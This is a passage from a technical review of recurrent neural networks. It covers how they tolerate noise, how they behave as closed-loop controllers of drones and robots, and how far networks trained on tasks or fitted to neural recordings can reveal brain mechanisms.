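A network can also tolerate noise by letting errors build up where they do no harm. In *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Ichikawa and Kaneko (2021) trained networks of 256 tanh units to decide which of two signals had the higher frequency. The second signal began about 30 time constants after the first ended, so the networks had to remember the first frequency during the gap.

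The trained network began to oscillate after the first signal, and by the end of the delay the size of the oscillation indicated the signal's frequency, with higher frequencies giving smaller oscillations. All the oscillations slowly grew towards the same final size, which erased the memory, but this took about a dozen times longer than the first signal and the delay together. The networks chose correctly more than 95 per cent of the time when the frequencies differed by more than 1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

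Ichikawa and Kaneko then trained networks with process noise. To keep these networks from resisting noise simply by saturating their units, they penalised activity until the networks were about as active as those trained without noise. The noise-trained networks still remembered better under noise, even at levels higher than those used in training.

Disturbed states in these networks ended up about the same distance from the original path whether or not training had included noise, but in different directions. In the noise-trained networks, the effect of a random push quickly collapsed into a few directions, mainly along the path of the oscillation. This made the oscillation run slightly early or late, which did not matter because the network stored the frequency in the oscillation's size.

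Park and colleagues propose storing values in the timing of oscillations, where the same error would be harmful. Whether a network is robust to noise therefore depends on which feature of its activity the readout uses. Ichikawa and Kaneko's networks are still vulnerable to noise that changes the size of the oscillation. To store a continuous range of frequencies, the oscillation has to be able to keep many different sizes throughout the delay, so a change in size stays in the memory. When Ichikawa and Kaneko limited the signals to five possible frequencies, training instead produced separate stable states, which can correct small errors in any direction.

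## Recurrent controllers in a feedback loop

When a recurrent network steers a drone or moves a robot's leg, its output affects what the sensors measure next. Engineers call this a closed loop. In an open loop, outputs have no effect on later inputs.

### How feedback corrects errors and creates them

Suppose a drone hovers p metres from its target and each command u moves it by u metres:

p(t+1) = p(t) + u(t)

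An open-loop controller replays a planned series of commands, so if a gust pushes a drone 1 metre off course, the drone stays 1 metre off course. A closed-loop controller that measures the drone's position p relative to its target and commands u = −0.3p removes 30 per cent of the error at each step. After ten steps, the drone is within 3 centimetres of its target.

Feedback can also destabilise a network that is stable on its own. Suppose that a hearing aid contains the one-unit network

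h(t+1) = 0.5 h(t) + x(t)

On its own, the network halves any error at each step. But if 60 per cent of its output leaks back into the microphone, the update becomes h(t+1) = 1.1 h(t), and errors grow by 10 per cent per step.

Delays can make a helpful correction harmful. The drone's command of −0.3p still works if the measured position is up to four steps old. If it is five steps old, the drone keeps correcting after passing the target and swings wider each time.

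Models of animal movement need delays too, because signals take time to travel along nerves. *MotorNet, a Python toolbox for controlling differentiable biomechanical effectors* (Codol, Michaels and colleagues, 2024) describes software in which a network drives simulated muscles and receives the limb's position and the muscles' lengths and speeds as its next input. Researchers can set separate delays for vision and for signals from the muscles, and add noise to the commands, the recurrent activity and both kinds of feedback. A network trained without these delays could control the simulated limb well, but in a way that would fail in an animal.

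### Low-rank and sparse controllers

A controller can also fail because its own mistakes lead to situations that did not occur in training. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* examines this problem in networks that learned from 100 recorded runs of an expert program and then acted on their own.

The researchers varied the structure of the recurrent weights. They built each 64 × 64 matrix as the product of a 64 × r matrix and an r × 64 matrix, so that activity could pass through it in only r directions. In some networks, they also fixed a random fraction s of the entries at zero. (Doing both usually raises the rank again, because zeroing random entries breaks the pattern that kept it low.)

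Training started from random 64 × 64 orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Reducing the rank to r leaves the spectral norm at 1 but lowers the spectral radius to about √(r/64). Removing most of the weights at random, a fraction s of them, lowers the spectral radius to about √(1−s) and the spectral norm to about 2√(1−s).

For example, a rank-5 matrix has 640 trainable weights, and a full matrix with 80 per cent of its entries removed has about 820. The rank-5 matrix typically shrinks a disturbance in a random direction to 28 per cent of its size, and the sparse matrix shrinks it to 45 per cent. The rank-5 matrix leaves the worst-case disturbance at full size, while the sparse matrix shrinks it to about 89 per cent. Low rank should therefore help more with unfamiliar conditions than with deliberate attacks.

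These figures describe the weights before training. Training changed the weights by more than their original size, so the study's theorems do not apply to the trained controllers. The trained low-rank and very sparse networks still tended to have smaller spectral radii.

The networks played two Atari games, Seaquest and Alien, and controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. To test the game controllers under unfamiliar conditions, the researchers brightened, darkened or blurred the image, added noise, or blanked out its centre. For HalfCheetah, they added noise to the sensor readings, dropped some of them, or shifted them all by a constant.

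They compared plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs with closed-form continuous-time networks, or CfCs. A CfC calculates two candidate states, A and B, and mixes them separately for each unit:

h(t+1) = m A + (1 − m) B

where m lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input and the previous state. The table gives scores in the altered games as a fraction of the expert's score under the same alterations.

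| Network | Seaquest, full | Seaquest, rank 5 | Seaquest, 80% removed | Alien, full | Alien, rank 5 | Alien, 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 1.28 | 1.12 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| LSTM | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Plain | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GRU | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The rank-5 networks beat the full ones in seven of these eight comparisons. The exception was the CfC in Seaquest, where the full network scored highest of all. This weakens the study's claim that low-rank CfCs are the most robust. Removing weights at random had mixed effects. In HalfCheetah, the choice of network hardly mattered, with all scores under altered conditions between about 0.80 and 0.92.

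Recurrence did not always help. A network without it scored 0.58 in the altered Seaquest and 0.67 in the altered Alien, scores at least as high as those of the full LSTM and the full plain network. The researchers argue that these games depend mostly on recent events, so a network with a long memory can pick up misleading patterns.

The scores are also erratic. In Alien, a rank-16 CfC scored 1.05 with 20 per cent of its weights removed and 0.30 with half removed. Each setting had only three training runs. Each input had only a 10 per cent chance of being altered, so the alterations were brief, and a controller that can ignore an occasional dark frame might still fail if the room stays dark.

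### Liquid networks on drones

CfCs are liquid neural networks, whose units respond at speeds that depend on the input. A CfC can also account for the time Δt since the last input by setting m = σ(−F Δt), where σ is the logistic function and the network calculates F from the input and the state. If F is 2 per second, A's weight is 0.45 after a tenth of a second and 0.12 after one second.

Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained liquid networks to fly a drone using only its camera (*Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, 2024). The drone had to approach a coloured sphere, hover, and turn left if the sphere was red or right if it was blue. The networks learned from simulated flights through a realistic copy of an indoor room.

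The researchers trained three liquid networks, each with 34 liquid units, on images taken at different rates, and compared them with an LSTM about 25 times as large. They tested all four at three images per second, first on a course of 100 spheres in a simple simulator and then on a course of two spheres in the realistic simulator. For the first course, they used networks trained on images from the simple simulator.

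| Network | Images per second in training | Average completed out of 100 | Average completed out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Varied from 1 to 10 | 56.1 | 1.72 |
| Liquid | 3 | 83.4 | 1.35 |
| Liquid | 9 | 2.3 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | 3 | 1.4 | 1.04 |

The liquid network trained at nine images per second did about as badly as the LSTM, so a liquid design alone does not make a controller robust to a change in timing. At three images per second, the liquid network did far better than the LSTM on the long course but only moderately better on the short one. The difference in size also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because a smaller LSTM might have generalised better.

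Quach and colleagues then trained liquid networks entirely in simulation and flew them on a real drone, including outdoors. This is stronger evidence than simulated flights alone, but it is not independent confirmation, because the team shares members with the low-rank study's team and with the group that developed liquid networks. *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025), a comparison of liquid and other recurrent networks, also cites flight navigation as evidence that liquid networks generalise well, but it relies on earlier work for this claim.

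A different group has since had success with a related design. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LNN-Fly*, built a controller that avoids obstacles using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. Its 32 recurrent units move towards a target state κ, which the network recalculates at each step. Leaving out an additional forgetting term, the update is

h(t+1) = α h(t) + (1 − α) κ, with α = exp(−ω Δt)

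where ω sets the speed. If ω is 10 per second, the state keeps 72 per cent of its old value between updates at 30 per second, and 51 per cent at 15 per second. Both correspond to a memory of a tenth of a second. A network that ignored Δt would keep 72 per cent in either case, so halving the update rate would double the length of its memory.

The forgetting term lets the network discard old information faster when the surroundings change. Huang and colleagues also varied the control interval during training and added sensor noise and delays. The drone completed all 20 indoor flights at various control rates. This is encouraging, but a controller with a 14 per cent chance of failing each flight would still complete all 20 about 5 per cent of the time. The study does not replicate the camera flights, because it used a different sensor, task and update.

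### Disturbing a walking robot

In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) studied an LSTM with 128 memory cells that controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The network set the torque of 12 joints every 20 milliseconds. While the robot walked, the network's state went around a loop once per gait cycle.

The researchers pushed the state in three trials. A push in the direction the state was already moving left the gait permanently ahead of or behind its original timing. When the same push pointed across the path, its effect soon faded. A third push, along a direction in which activity varied much less, had little effect. The robot kept walking in all three trials, and Rush and colleagues report that the activity returned to normal in less than half a gait cycle, or about 0.2 seconds at this speed. After the first push, the activity returned to the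 same loop with its timing shifted, which did no harm because the robot did not have to keep time with anything else.

The recovery may be due as much to the robot's body and sensors as to the recurrent connections. When the researchers fixed all the recurrent activity at its average values, the robot still walked, though at 1.6 instead of 2 metres per second. But fixing seven selected memory cells at their averages cut the recovery rate from 100 to 3 per cent in trials with a stronger shove to the body, a sideways force of 3.5 times the robot's weight for 80 milliseconds at the start of a gait cycle.

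Recovery from strong shoves also depended on their timing, and fell from 98 per cent for those at the start of the gait cycle to 5 per cent for those 200 milliseconds later. Three pushes to the internal state are therefore too few to establish how robust the controller is to such disturbances.

In another test, the researchers set the forward-speed signal to zero while the robot walked. The robot sped up until it fell. They attribute this to positive feedback, but a signal fixed at zero provides no feedback. A simpler explanation is that the network kept receiving a speed below the one requested, and so kept speeding the robot up.

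### Adapting a damaged network while it runs

Most controllers keep their weights fixed after training. Pourcel, Goldmann and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive control of recurrent neural networks using conceptors*, describe a way to adjust a network while it runs. A conceptor is a matrix that keeps the state close to the patterns of activity it had during training. If R records how the units' activities vary together, the conceptor is

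C = R (R + γ⁻² I)⁻¹

The network multiplies its state by the conceptor C at every step. This scales the activity along a direction by v/(v + γ⁻²), where v is the variance R gives for that direction. With γ⁻² = 0.001, the conceptor keeps 99 per cent of the activity in a direction with variance 0.1, but only 9 per cent in one with variance 0.0001.

A fixed conceptor, C, may no longer suit a damaged network, so the adaptive version updates C at every step. One part of the update changes C to let through more of the network's current activity, and another pulls C towards the version saved before the damage. The network can then settle into a slightly different pattern without entirely losing the original one.

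Pourcel and colleagues tested this on a reservoir of 1,500 units that had learned from motion-capture data to generate the movements of a running person. As in reservoir forecasting, the network received its own output as feedback, rather than signals from a physical body. The researchers then silenced 200 randomly chosen units. The figure froze in about half of ten trials with a fixed conceptor, but kept running slightly more slowly with the adaptive one.

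The chaotic reservoirs that Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues tested failed after losing a single neuron, but they had to reproduce a wave with the right timing. Pourcel and colleagues first checked only whether the cycle continued, then aligned the timing of the two outputs before measuring the remaining error. The adaptive conceptor therefore preserved the movement but not its exact timing, and a robot that had to catch a ball would need both. The method also works only if the saved conceptor and the update calculation survive the damage.

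### Real machines and guarantees for the whole loop

Simulations often leave out the faults that feedback can amplify. In simulation, the legged robot's controller received the robot's speed directly, with random noise, every 20 milliseconds. A real robot has to estimate its speed, and the estimate may be consistently too low or arrive late. The robot fell after its speed signal was set to zero, which suggests that steady sensor errors should be tested separately. Huang and colleagues list inaccurate physics, irregular sensing, old measurements and changing control rates among the reasons that drones fly worse outside simulation.

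A proof could cover conditions that nobody has tested, but, as Knight argued, it has to include the machine. One standard result, the small-gain theorem, uses only a gain bound for each part. Suppose the network's output is at most γ₁ times its input, and the machine returns at most γ₂ times that output plus an outside disturbance d. If γ₁γ₂ is below 1, then

|x| ≤ |d| / (1 − γ₁γ₂)

where x is the network's input. The hearing-aid network has a gain of 2, so the theorem guarantees stability if the feedback is weaker than 0.5 in either direction. This test can be too strict. A feedback of −0.5 fails it, even though it would cancel the network's old state in a single step.

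The small-gain theorem cannot be applied directly to a hovering drone, because the drone adds up velocity errors without limit and so has infinite gain. A proof would have to cover the network and the drone together, and for a camera-based controller it would also need a reliable description of how the image changes as the drone moves. Network size is a lesser obstacle, since Revay and colleagues trained contracting networks with guaranteed gain bounds and about 118,000 parameters, while the liquid drone controllers have roughly 12,000.

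The form of the update in *LNN-Fly* does not guarantee stability either. Each unit moves towards its target, but the target depends on the state. If a small error in the state moves the target by 1.5 times as much, then with α = 0.72 the error grows by 14 per cent per step. The evidence that this controller is safe comes from its test flights.

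## What a trained network can show about a brain

Unlike an engineer who only needs a working drone controller, a neuroscientist who trains a network on an animal's task wants to know how the animal's brain performs it. The usual argument has three steps:

1. The network performs the task, or reproduces activity recorded from the brain.
2. Its activity resembles the brain's.
3. It therefore works by the same mechanism as the brain.

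Researchers can measure how well a trained network performs and how closely it resembles a brain, but they can conclude that the two share a mechanism only if few other mechanisms would perform as well and look the same. For example, a persistent pattern and an amplifying chain can both carry a number through a delay. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this problem is general. Many incompatible mechanisms would produce essentially the same data in the complex observational settings where machine learning does best, so accurate prediction is not enough to identify the right one.

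### Training on a task and fitting to recordings

A task-trained network learns only to produce the right output, as Goudar and Buonomano's digit-drawing networks did. Its training uses no brain recordings, so any resemblance to a brain is some evidence that the two share a mechanism.

A fitted network, also called a data-constrained network, learns to reproduce recordings of neural activity, usually with one unit for each recorded neuron. The model of mouse premotor cortex by Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues is an example. Because training forces such a network to resemble the brain, the resemblance shows little except that training worked. The advantage is that each unit stands for a particular neuron, so researchers can silence units in the model to predict the effect of silencing the same neurons in the animal.

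### Different solutions to the same task

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, first trained 10,000 networks of two tanh units, each from different random weights, to move their activity from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten time constants. Some networks had a stable resting state near the target. In others, the activity travelled around a loop that passed near the target. In the rest, it passed through the target once and then faded to zero. All three types performed the task, but they would behave differently if they kept running after the deadline.

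They then trained 400 plain networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three tasks from neuroscience. In interval reproduction, the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and has to wait for the same interval before responding. Some networks timed both intervals with a single path through state space. In these networks, the first pulse started a countdown of about 50 steps, and the second moved the activity back to an earlier point on the path. Other networks used a separate path for each interval. Four types of solution accounted for 93 per cent of the networks.

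The networks behaved differently when given unfamiliar inputs. When the second pulse came too late, a network that used a single path responded before the pulse arrived. In another task, the networks had to compare the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. One network remembered the first pulse in nearly resting states and another in oscillations. Both were accurate on the training examples, but the oscillating network's output began to oscillate when the pulses were larger and the delays longer.

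Researchers cannot run an animal's brain indefinitely to see where its activity settles. Turner and colleagues therefore tried to predict the type of solution from activity during ordinary trials. They did better than chance but confused two common types that differed only in what happened after the response.

There is also evidence that some features are nearly universal. In a 2019 study, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained thousands of networks, systematically varying their designs and settings. According to Turner and colleagues, the study found that the shape of the activity varied a great deal, but the underlying dynamical structures, such as fixed points, were largely the same. Turner and colleagues examined one task from that study, context-dependent integration, in which the network receives two noisy signals and has to add up the one that a cue selects. They too found differences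 of degree but not of kind. They suggest that a task leaves less room for different solutions if it requires an informative output at every moment instead of one answer at the end.

### Measuring the variety

Solution degeneracy is the existence of many different solutions to one task. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured it at three levels. They trained 3,400 plain networks on four tasks: comparing two pulses, remembering the last pulse on each of several channels, generating sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They compared the networks in groups of 50.

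To measure differences in behaviour, they doubled the length of the delay or the whole trial and calculated the spread of the networks' errors. For the dynamics, they found the linear rule that best predicted each network's next activity, and measured how far apart two networks' rules remained after the best possible rotation. For the weights, they calculated

d = min ‖W₁ − Pᵀ W₂ P‖

where P reorders the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible. Without this step, two identical networks with differently numbered units would seem different.

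| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Less varied | More varied | Less varied |
| Stronger feature learning | Less varied | More varied | More varied |
| Larger network | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | Less varied | Less varied | Less varied |

Feature learning is how much training reshapes a network's activity instead of relying on the random patterns it started with. The first two rows support the common practice of comparing dynamics instead of weights, since the dynamics became more alike while the weights moved further apart. But strong feature learning also made behaviour on longer trials less consistent, so networks that behave similarly on the trained task may still behave differently beyond it.

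The effect of network size on the weights may come partly from the distance measure. Huang and colleagues compared networks of different sizes by dividing the distance between two weight matrices by the number of weights. Given how they scaled the weights, this would give larger networks smaller distances even if the weights were random.

A penalty used in training can make 50 networks arrive at the same kind of solution, the kind it favours. That similarity is evidence about a brain only if the brain is under similar pressure.

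Networks trained on the same task can share some features and differ in others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms, from 4 to 50 cycles per second. In every network, a distinct group of neurons produced the slowest rhythm. But how a network switched between a given pair of rhythms varied between training runs. The mechanisms included changing which neurons were active, shifting their average activity, and changing their relative timing. A researcher who analysed only one network could not have known which of its features all 20 shared.

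### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for other solutions by penalising networks for resembling earlier ones. They trained a reference network in the usual way, then trained a second with the loss

L′ = L + λ S

where L is the error on the task, S is the fraction of the reference network's activity that a linear formula can predict from the new network's activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They excluded the activity that drives the output, because two networks that perform the same task must have that in common. A third network can then receive a penalty for resembling either of the first two.

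The direction of prediction matters. If the penalty applied to predicting the new network from the reference, the new network could keep the old solution and lower the penalty by adding a large amount of irrelevant activity.

One of their tasks was context-dependent integration, where Turner and colleagues had found little variety. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 ordinary networks, ten at each of four initial weight strengths. All 40 stored the running total along a line of resting or nearly resting states, with a separate line for each context. The penalised networks used oscillations instead, and their fixed points were unstable and did not store the total. In another task, the networks had to remember the last pulse on each of three channels. Ordinary networks do this with eight stable states, one for each combination of pulses, but the penalised networks did it without fixed-point attractors.

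The agreement among ordinary networks therefore reflects the training method as well as the task. The slow manifolds that Ságodi and colleagues found in trained networks may also partly reflect the training method. Qian and Pehlevan also cite a 2025 study by Pagan and colleagues, in which many networks trained on a decision-making version of the integration task covered only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with neural recordings.

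However, the existence of an alternative solution does not make it likely that a brain uses it. A brain is not penalized for resembling a reference network, and it may favor simple solutions. Still, some of the alternatives outperformed ordinary networks in difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

### Fitting only some of the neurons

Fitting a network to recordings narrows the range of possible networks, because the network has to match the activity of particular neurons. But even a recording of tens of thousands of neurons covers only a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits. The unrecorded neurons influence the recorded ones, and a fitted network has to reproduce this influence in some other way.

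In *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (2024), Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues simulated two circuits that add up an input over time. One was a line attractor, and the other was a chain, which has no self-sustaining pattern of activity. They recorded 5 per cent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear model with five hidden variables.

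Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well. In both, the longest time constant was at least 64 times the next longest, and earlier researchers had treated a ratio above 2 as a sign of a line attractor. The model of the chain therefore contained an attractor that the chain did not have.

A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose that every neuron in a chain receives independent noise of strength σ and drives the next neuron with a weight of 1. A researcher records only the last neuron and fits the model

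dh/dt = −h + a h + noise

with time measured in units of the neuron's time constant. With unlimited data, the fitted self-connection is

a = 1 − σ²/(2v)

where v is the variance of the neuron's activity. A neuron on its own has a variance of σ²/2, which correctly gives a = 0. In a chain of 1,000 neurons, noise from the earlier neurons raises the variance of the last one to about 36 times this value, which gives a ≈ 0.97. The neuron appears to hold its activity for 36 time constants by exciting itself, when it is actually passing on slow signals from neurons that the researcher did not record. A longer recording would not correct the error, because the formula already assumes unlimited data.

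Qian and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any fixed number of neurons recorded from the end of the chain. As the chain gets longer, the largest eigenvalue of the fitted weights approaches 1 and the others approach 0, as in a line attractor.

This mistake would also lead to wrong conclusions about robustness. A chain tolerates weight errors better than a line attractor does, but its length limits how long it can hold a memory.

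A real line attractor, by contrast, still appears in the fitted network when the recording is partial. Qian and colleagues show that if a linear network with symmetric weights is close enough to a perfect line attractor, the fitted network will be one too. Finding a line attractor in a fitted network is therefore weak evidence that the brain has one, while failing to find one would be stronger evidence that it does not. They found that in nonlinear networks, partial recording could also create false stable states and oscillations.

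In *CORNN*, Dinc, Shai and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about fitted networks. Their method trains each unit to predict its neuron's activity one step ahead from the recorded activity. In simulations, this made training about 100 times faster than with earlier methods. They report that the fitted networks recovered the attractors of simulated circuits even when fitted to recordings from only a small proportion of the neurons.

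This does not contradict the result for chains. One of Dinc and colleagues' test cases was remembering pulses on three channels, which ordinary networks do with real attractors. A direct test would be to fit a few neurons from a long chain and check that no attractor appears. Dinc and colleagues exclude self-connections, because a neuron's activity changes so little in one step that a self-connection would seem to explain most of it. This rules out the exact error in the one-neuron example, but two neurons that excite each other could have the same effect as a self-connection.

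Anatomical information can help a model recover the connections in a circuit. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models of a simulated zebrafish circuit in which one population of neurons receives input from another. An unconstrained model largely failed to capture this input and replaced it with false recurrent activity within the receiving population. A model also given a map of the possible connections between the populations, but not their strengths, recovered which connections were excitatory or inhibitory and the pattern of their strengths.

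Recording more neurons would also help. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) finds that dynamics reconstructed from recordings of very few of a circuit's neurons can differ greatly from the true ones, even if researchers know the circuit's equations.

### Predicting an intervention

In some cases, even a complete recording cannot identify the mechanism. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*. Two brain areas, A and B, are active together on half the trials and silent together on the rest. Area A may receive an input on half the trials and activate B. Or each area may receive its own independent input on 29 per cent of trials and activate the other, because at least one of the two inputs then arrives on about half the trials. Or a shared input may activate both areas, with no connection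 between them.

| Mechanism | Both active, no intervention (%) | A active with B switched off (%) | B active with A switched off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A activates B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Each activates the other | 50 | 29 | 29 |
| A shared input activates both | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an intervention, the three mechanisms produce identical activity. Switching off B shows whether A depends on it.

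Neuroscientists can silence a brain area with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light. They shine light on the area's inhibitory neurons, which then suppress the others. Sourmpis and colleagues tested whether fitted networks could predict the effects of such interventions without being trained on any examples of them.

They started with two simulated circuits of 500 spiking neurons, divided into areas A and B. Only one circuit had connections from B back to A, but the two behaved almost identically when left alone. The researchers fitted an ordinary network and a biologically constrained one to 1,000 trials from each circuit. The constrained network had four additional features:

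- each neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all, a rule known as Dale's law;
- inhibitory neurons connect only to neurons in their own area;
- a penalty keeps connections between areas sparse;
- neurons communicate by spikes.

The researchers then stimulated or silenced area B in the circuits and in the fitted networks. The table shows the distance between the network's activity and the circuit's in each case. Lower numbers mean a better match.

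| Fitted network | No feedback, undisturbed | No feedback, B disturbed | Feedback, undisturbed | Feedback, B disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.16 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.22 |
| Constrained | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Constrained, without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 2.21 |
| Constrained, without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.19 |
| Constrained, without sparsity | 0.20 | 1.37 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
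| Constrained, without spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

The ordinary networks matched the undisturbed activity best but predicted the effects of disturbing area B poorly. Silencing B made area A respond on every trial in these networks, while in the circuits it changed the response rate by no more than about 3 percentage points. Averaged over all the interventions, the ordinary networks mispredicted the change in response rate by 48.5 percentage points and the constrained ones by 7.

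Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement. Together, they ensure that light on an inhibitory neuron in B has the right immediate effect, which is to suppress neurons in B but not in A. Without local inhibition, the stimulated neurons in B could directly suppress A. Spikes and sparsity made no significant difference overall, and the results without sparsity varied widely between networks.

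The simulation gave the constrained network an advantage, however, because Sourmpis and colleagues built the circuits with spiking neurons, Dale's law and local inhibition, and gave the fitted networks the correct values of everything except the recurrent weights. Data from mice provide a fairer test.

The mice had to detect a whisker movement, wait one second for a sound, and then lick a spout. The researchers fitted networks to 1,500 neurons from six areas of the cortex, combining recordings from different sessions. They then used the networks to predict how silencing each area at various stages of the task would change how often the mice licked. The average error was 21 percentage points for the ordinary networks and 16 for the constrained ones. Dale's law and local inhibition again improved the predictions most, but the ordinary networks again fitted the undisturbed activity better.

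Reducing the error by about a quarter is a useful but modest improvement. The constrained networks made accurate predictions for three of the six areas and tended to underestimate the effects of silencing the other three. The comparison also involved only three to six networks of each type.

### Choosing which neurons to stimulate

A network that predicts interventions well could also help researchers plan them. Let Y be the total jaw movement in a trial and uᵢ(t) the input current to neuron i at time t. A small added current Δuᵢ(t) changes the movement by approximately

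ΔY ≈ Σ [∂Y/∂uᵢ(t)] Δuᵢ(t)

where the sum covers the stimulated neurons and times. One backward pass through the network gives all these derivatives, just as it gives an attacker the most damaging changes to an input.

Sourmpis and colleagues used the derivatives to choose 20 neurons for each 100-millisecond period, then repeated the simulated trial while stimulating those neurons. Stimulating the neurons with the highest derivatives increased the jaw movement, and stimulating those with the lowest reduced it.

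They propose using this method during an experiment. A computer would record an animal's activity until 100 milliseconds before its decision, find the most similar trial in a bank of simulations, and stimulate the neurons with the highest derivatives in that trial. They have tried this only on another fitted network that stood in for the mouse. The method would probably work less well in a real mouse, because the model makes errors for half of the areas.

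Such an experiment would be a stricter test than silencing a whole area, because the model would have to identify the few neurons that matter at a particular moment.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

Predicting the effect of an intervention is a harder test than matching activity because interventions break up patterns that normally occur together. If two areas are always active together, a model can have the connections between them wrong and still fit every recording, but silencing one area exposes the error. In both the simulated circuits and the mice, networks with a closer fit to the undisturbed activity made worse predictions, so researchers cannot rely on the quality of the fit to choose between models.

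But an intervention tests only the parts of a mechanism that affect its outcome. In the example with two areas, switching off B cannot show whether A connects to B or both receive a shared input, because A is active on half the trials in either case. Researchers would also have to switch off A to find out.

The mouse experiment has similar limits. It compared only how often the mice licked, so a model could predict the licking correctly even if it misrepresented the neural activity behind it. The light affected many neurons for a relatively long time, which may be why spikes made so little difference. An experiment that depended on precise timing might show that spikes matter. Sourmpis and colleagues also say their method is not suitable for recovering individual synapses.

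Knowing a system's hidden state does not reveal its mechanism. *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) draws this conclusion from models trained on the input current and voltage of a single neuron.

*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives theoretical conditions under which data that include interventions determine a circuit's hidden dynamics, up to a choice of coordinates. One condition is that different hidden states always produce different recordings. This condition can fail when researchers discard the channels closest to the stimulation, which they often must do because the stimulation obscures the neural signal there.

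Alternative solutions can help researchers choose informative experiments. If two networks match the recordings but use different mechanisms, researchers can look for an intervention for which the networks predict different results, and try it on the animal. The efficiency account of premotor cortex needs a test of this kind, because the evidence for it so far is a resemblance between model and brain. The intervention doesn't always have to act on the brain directly. In the interval task, researchers would only need to delay the second pulse and see whether the animal responds before it arrives.
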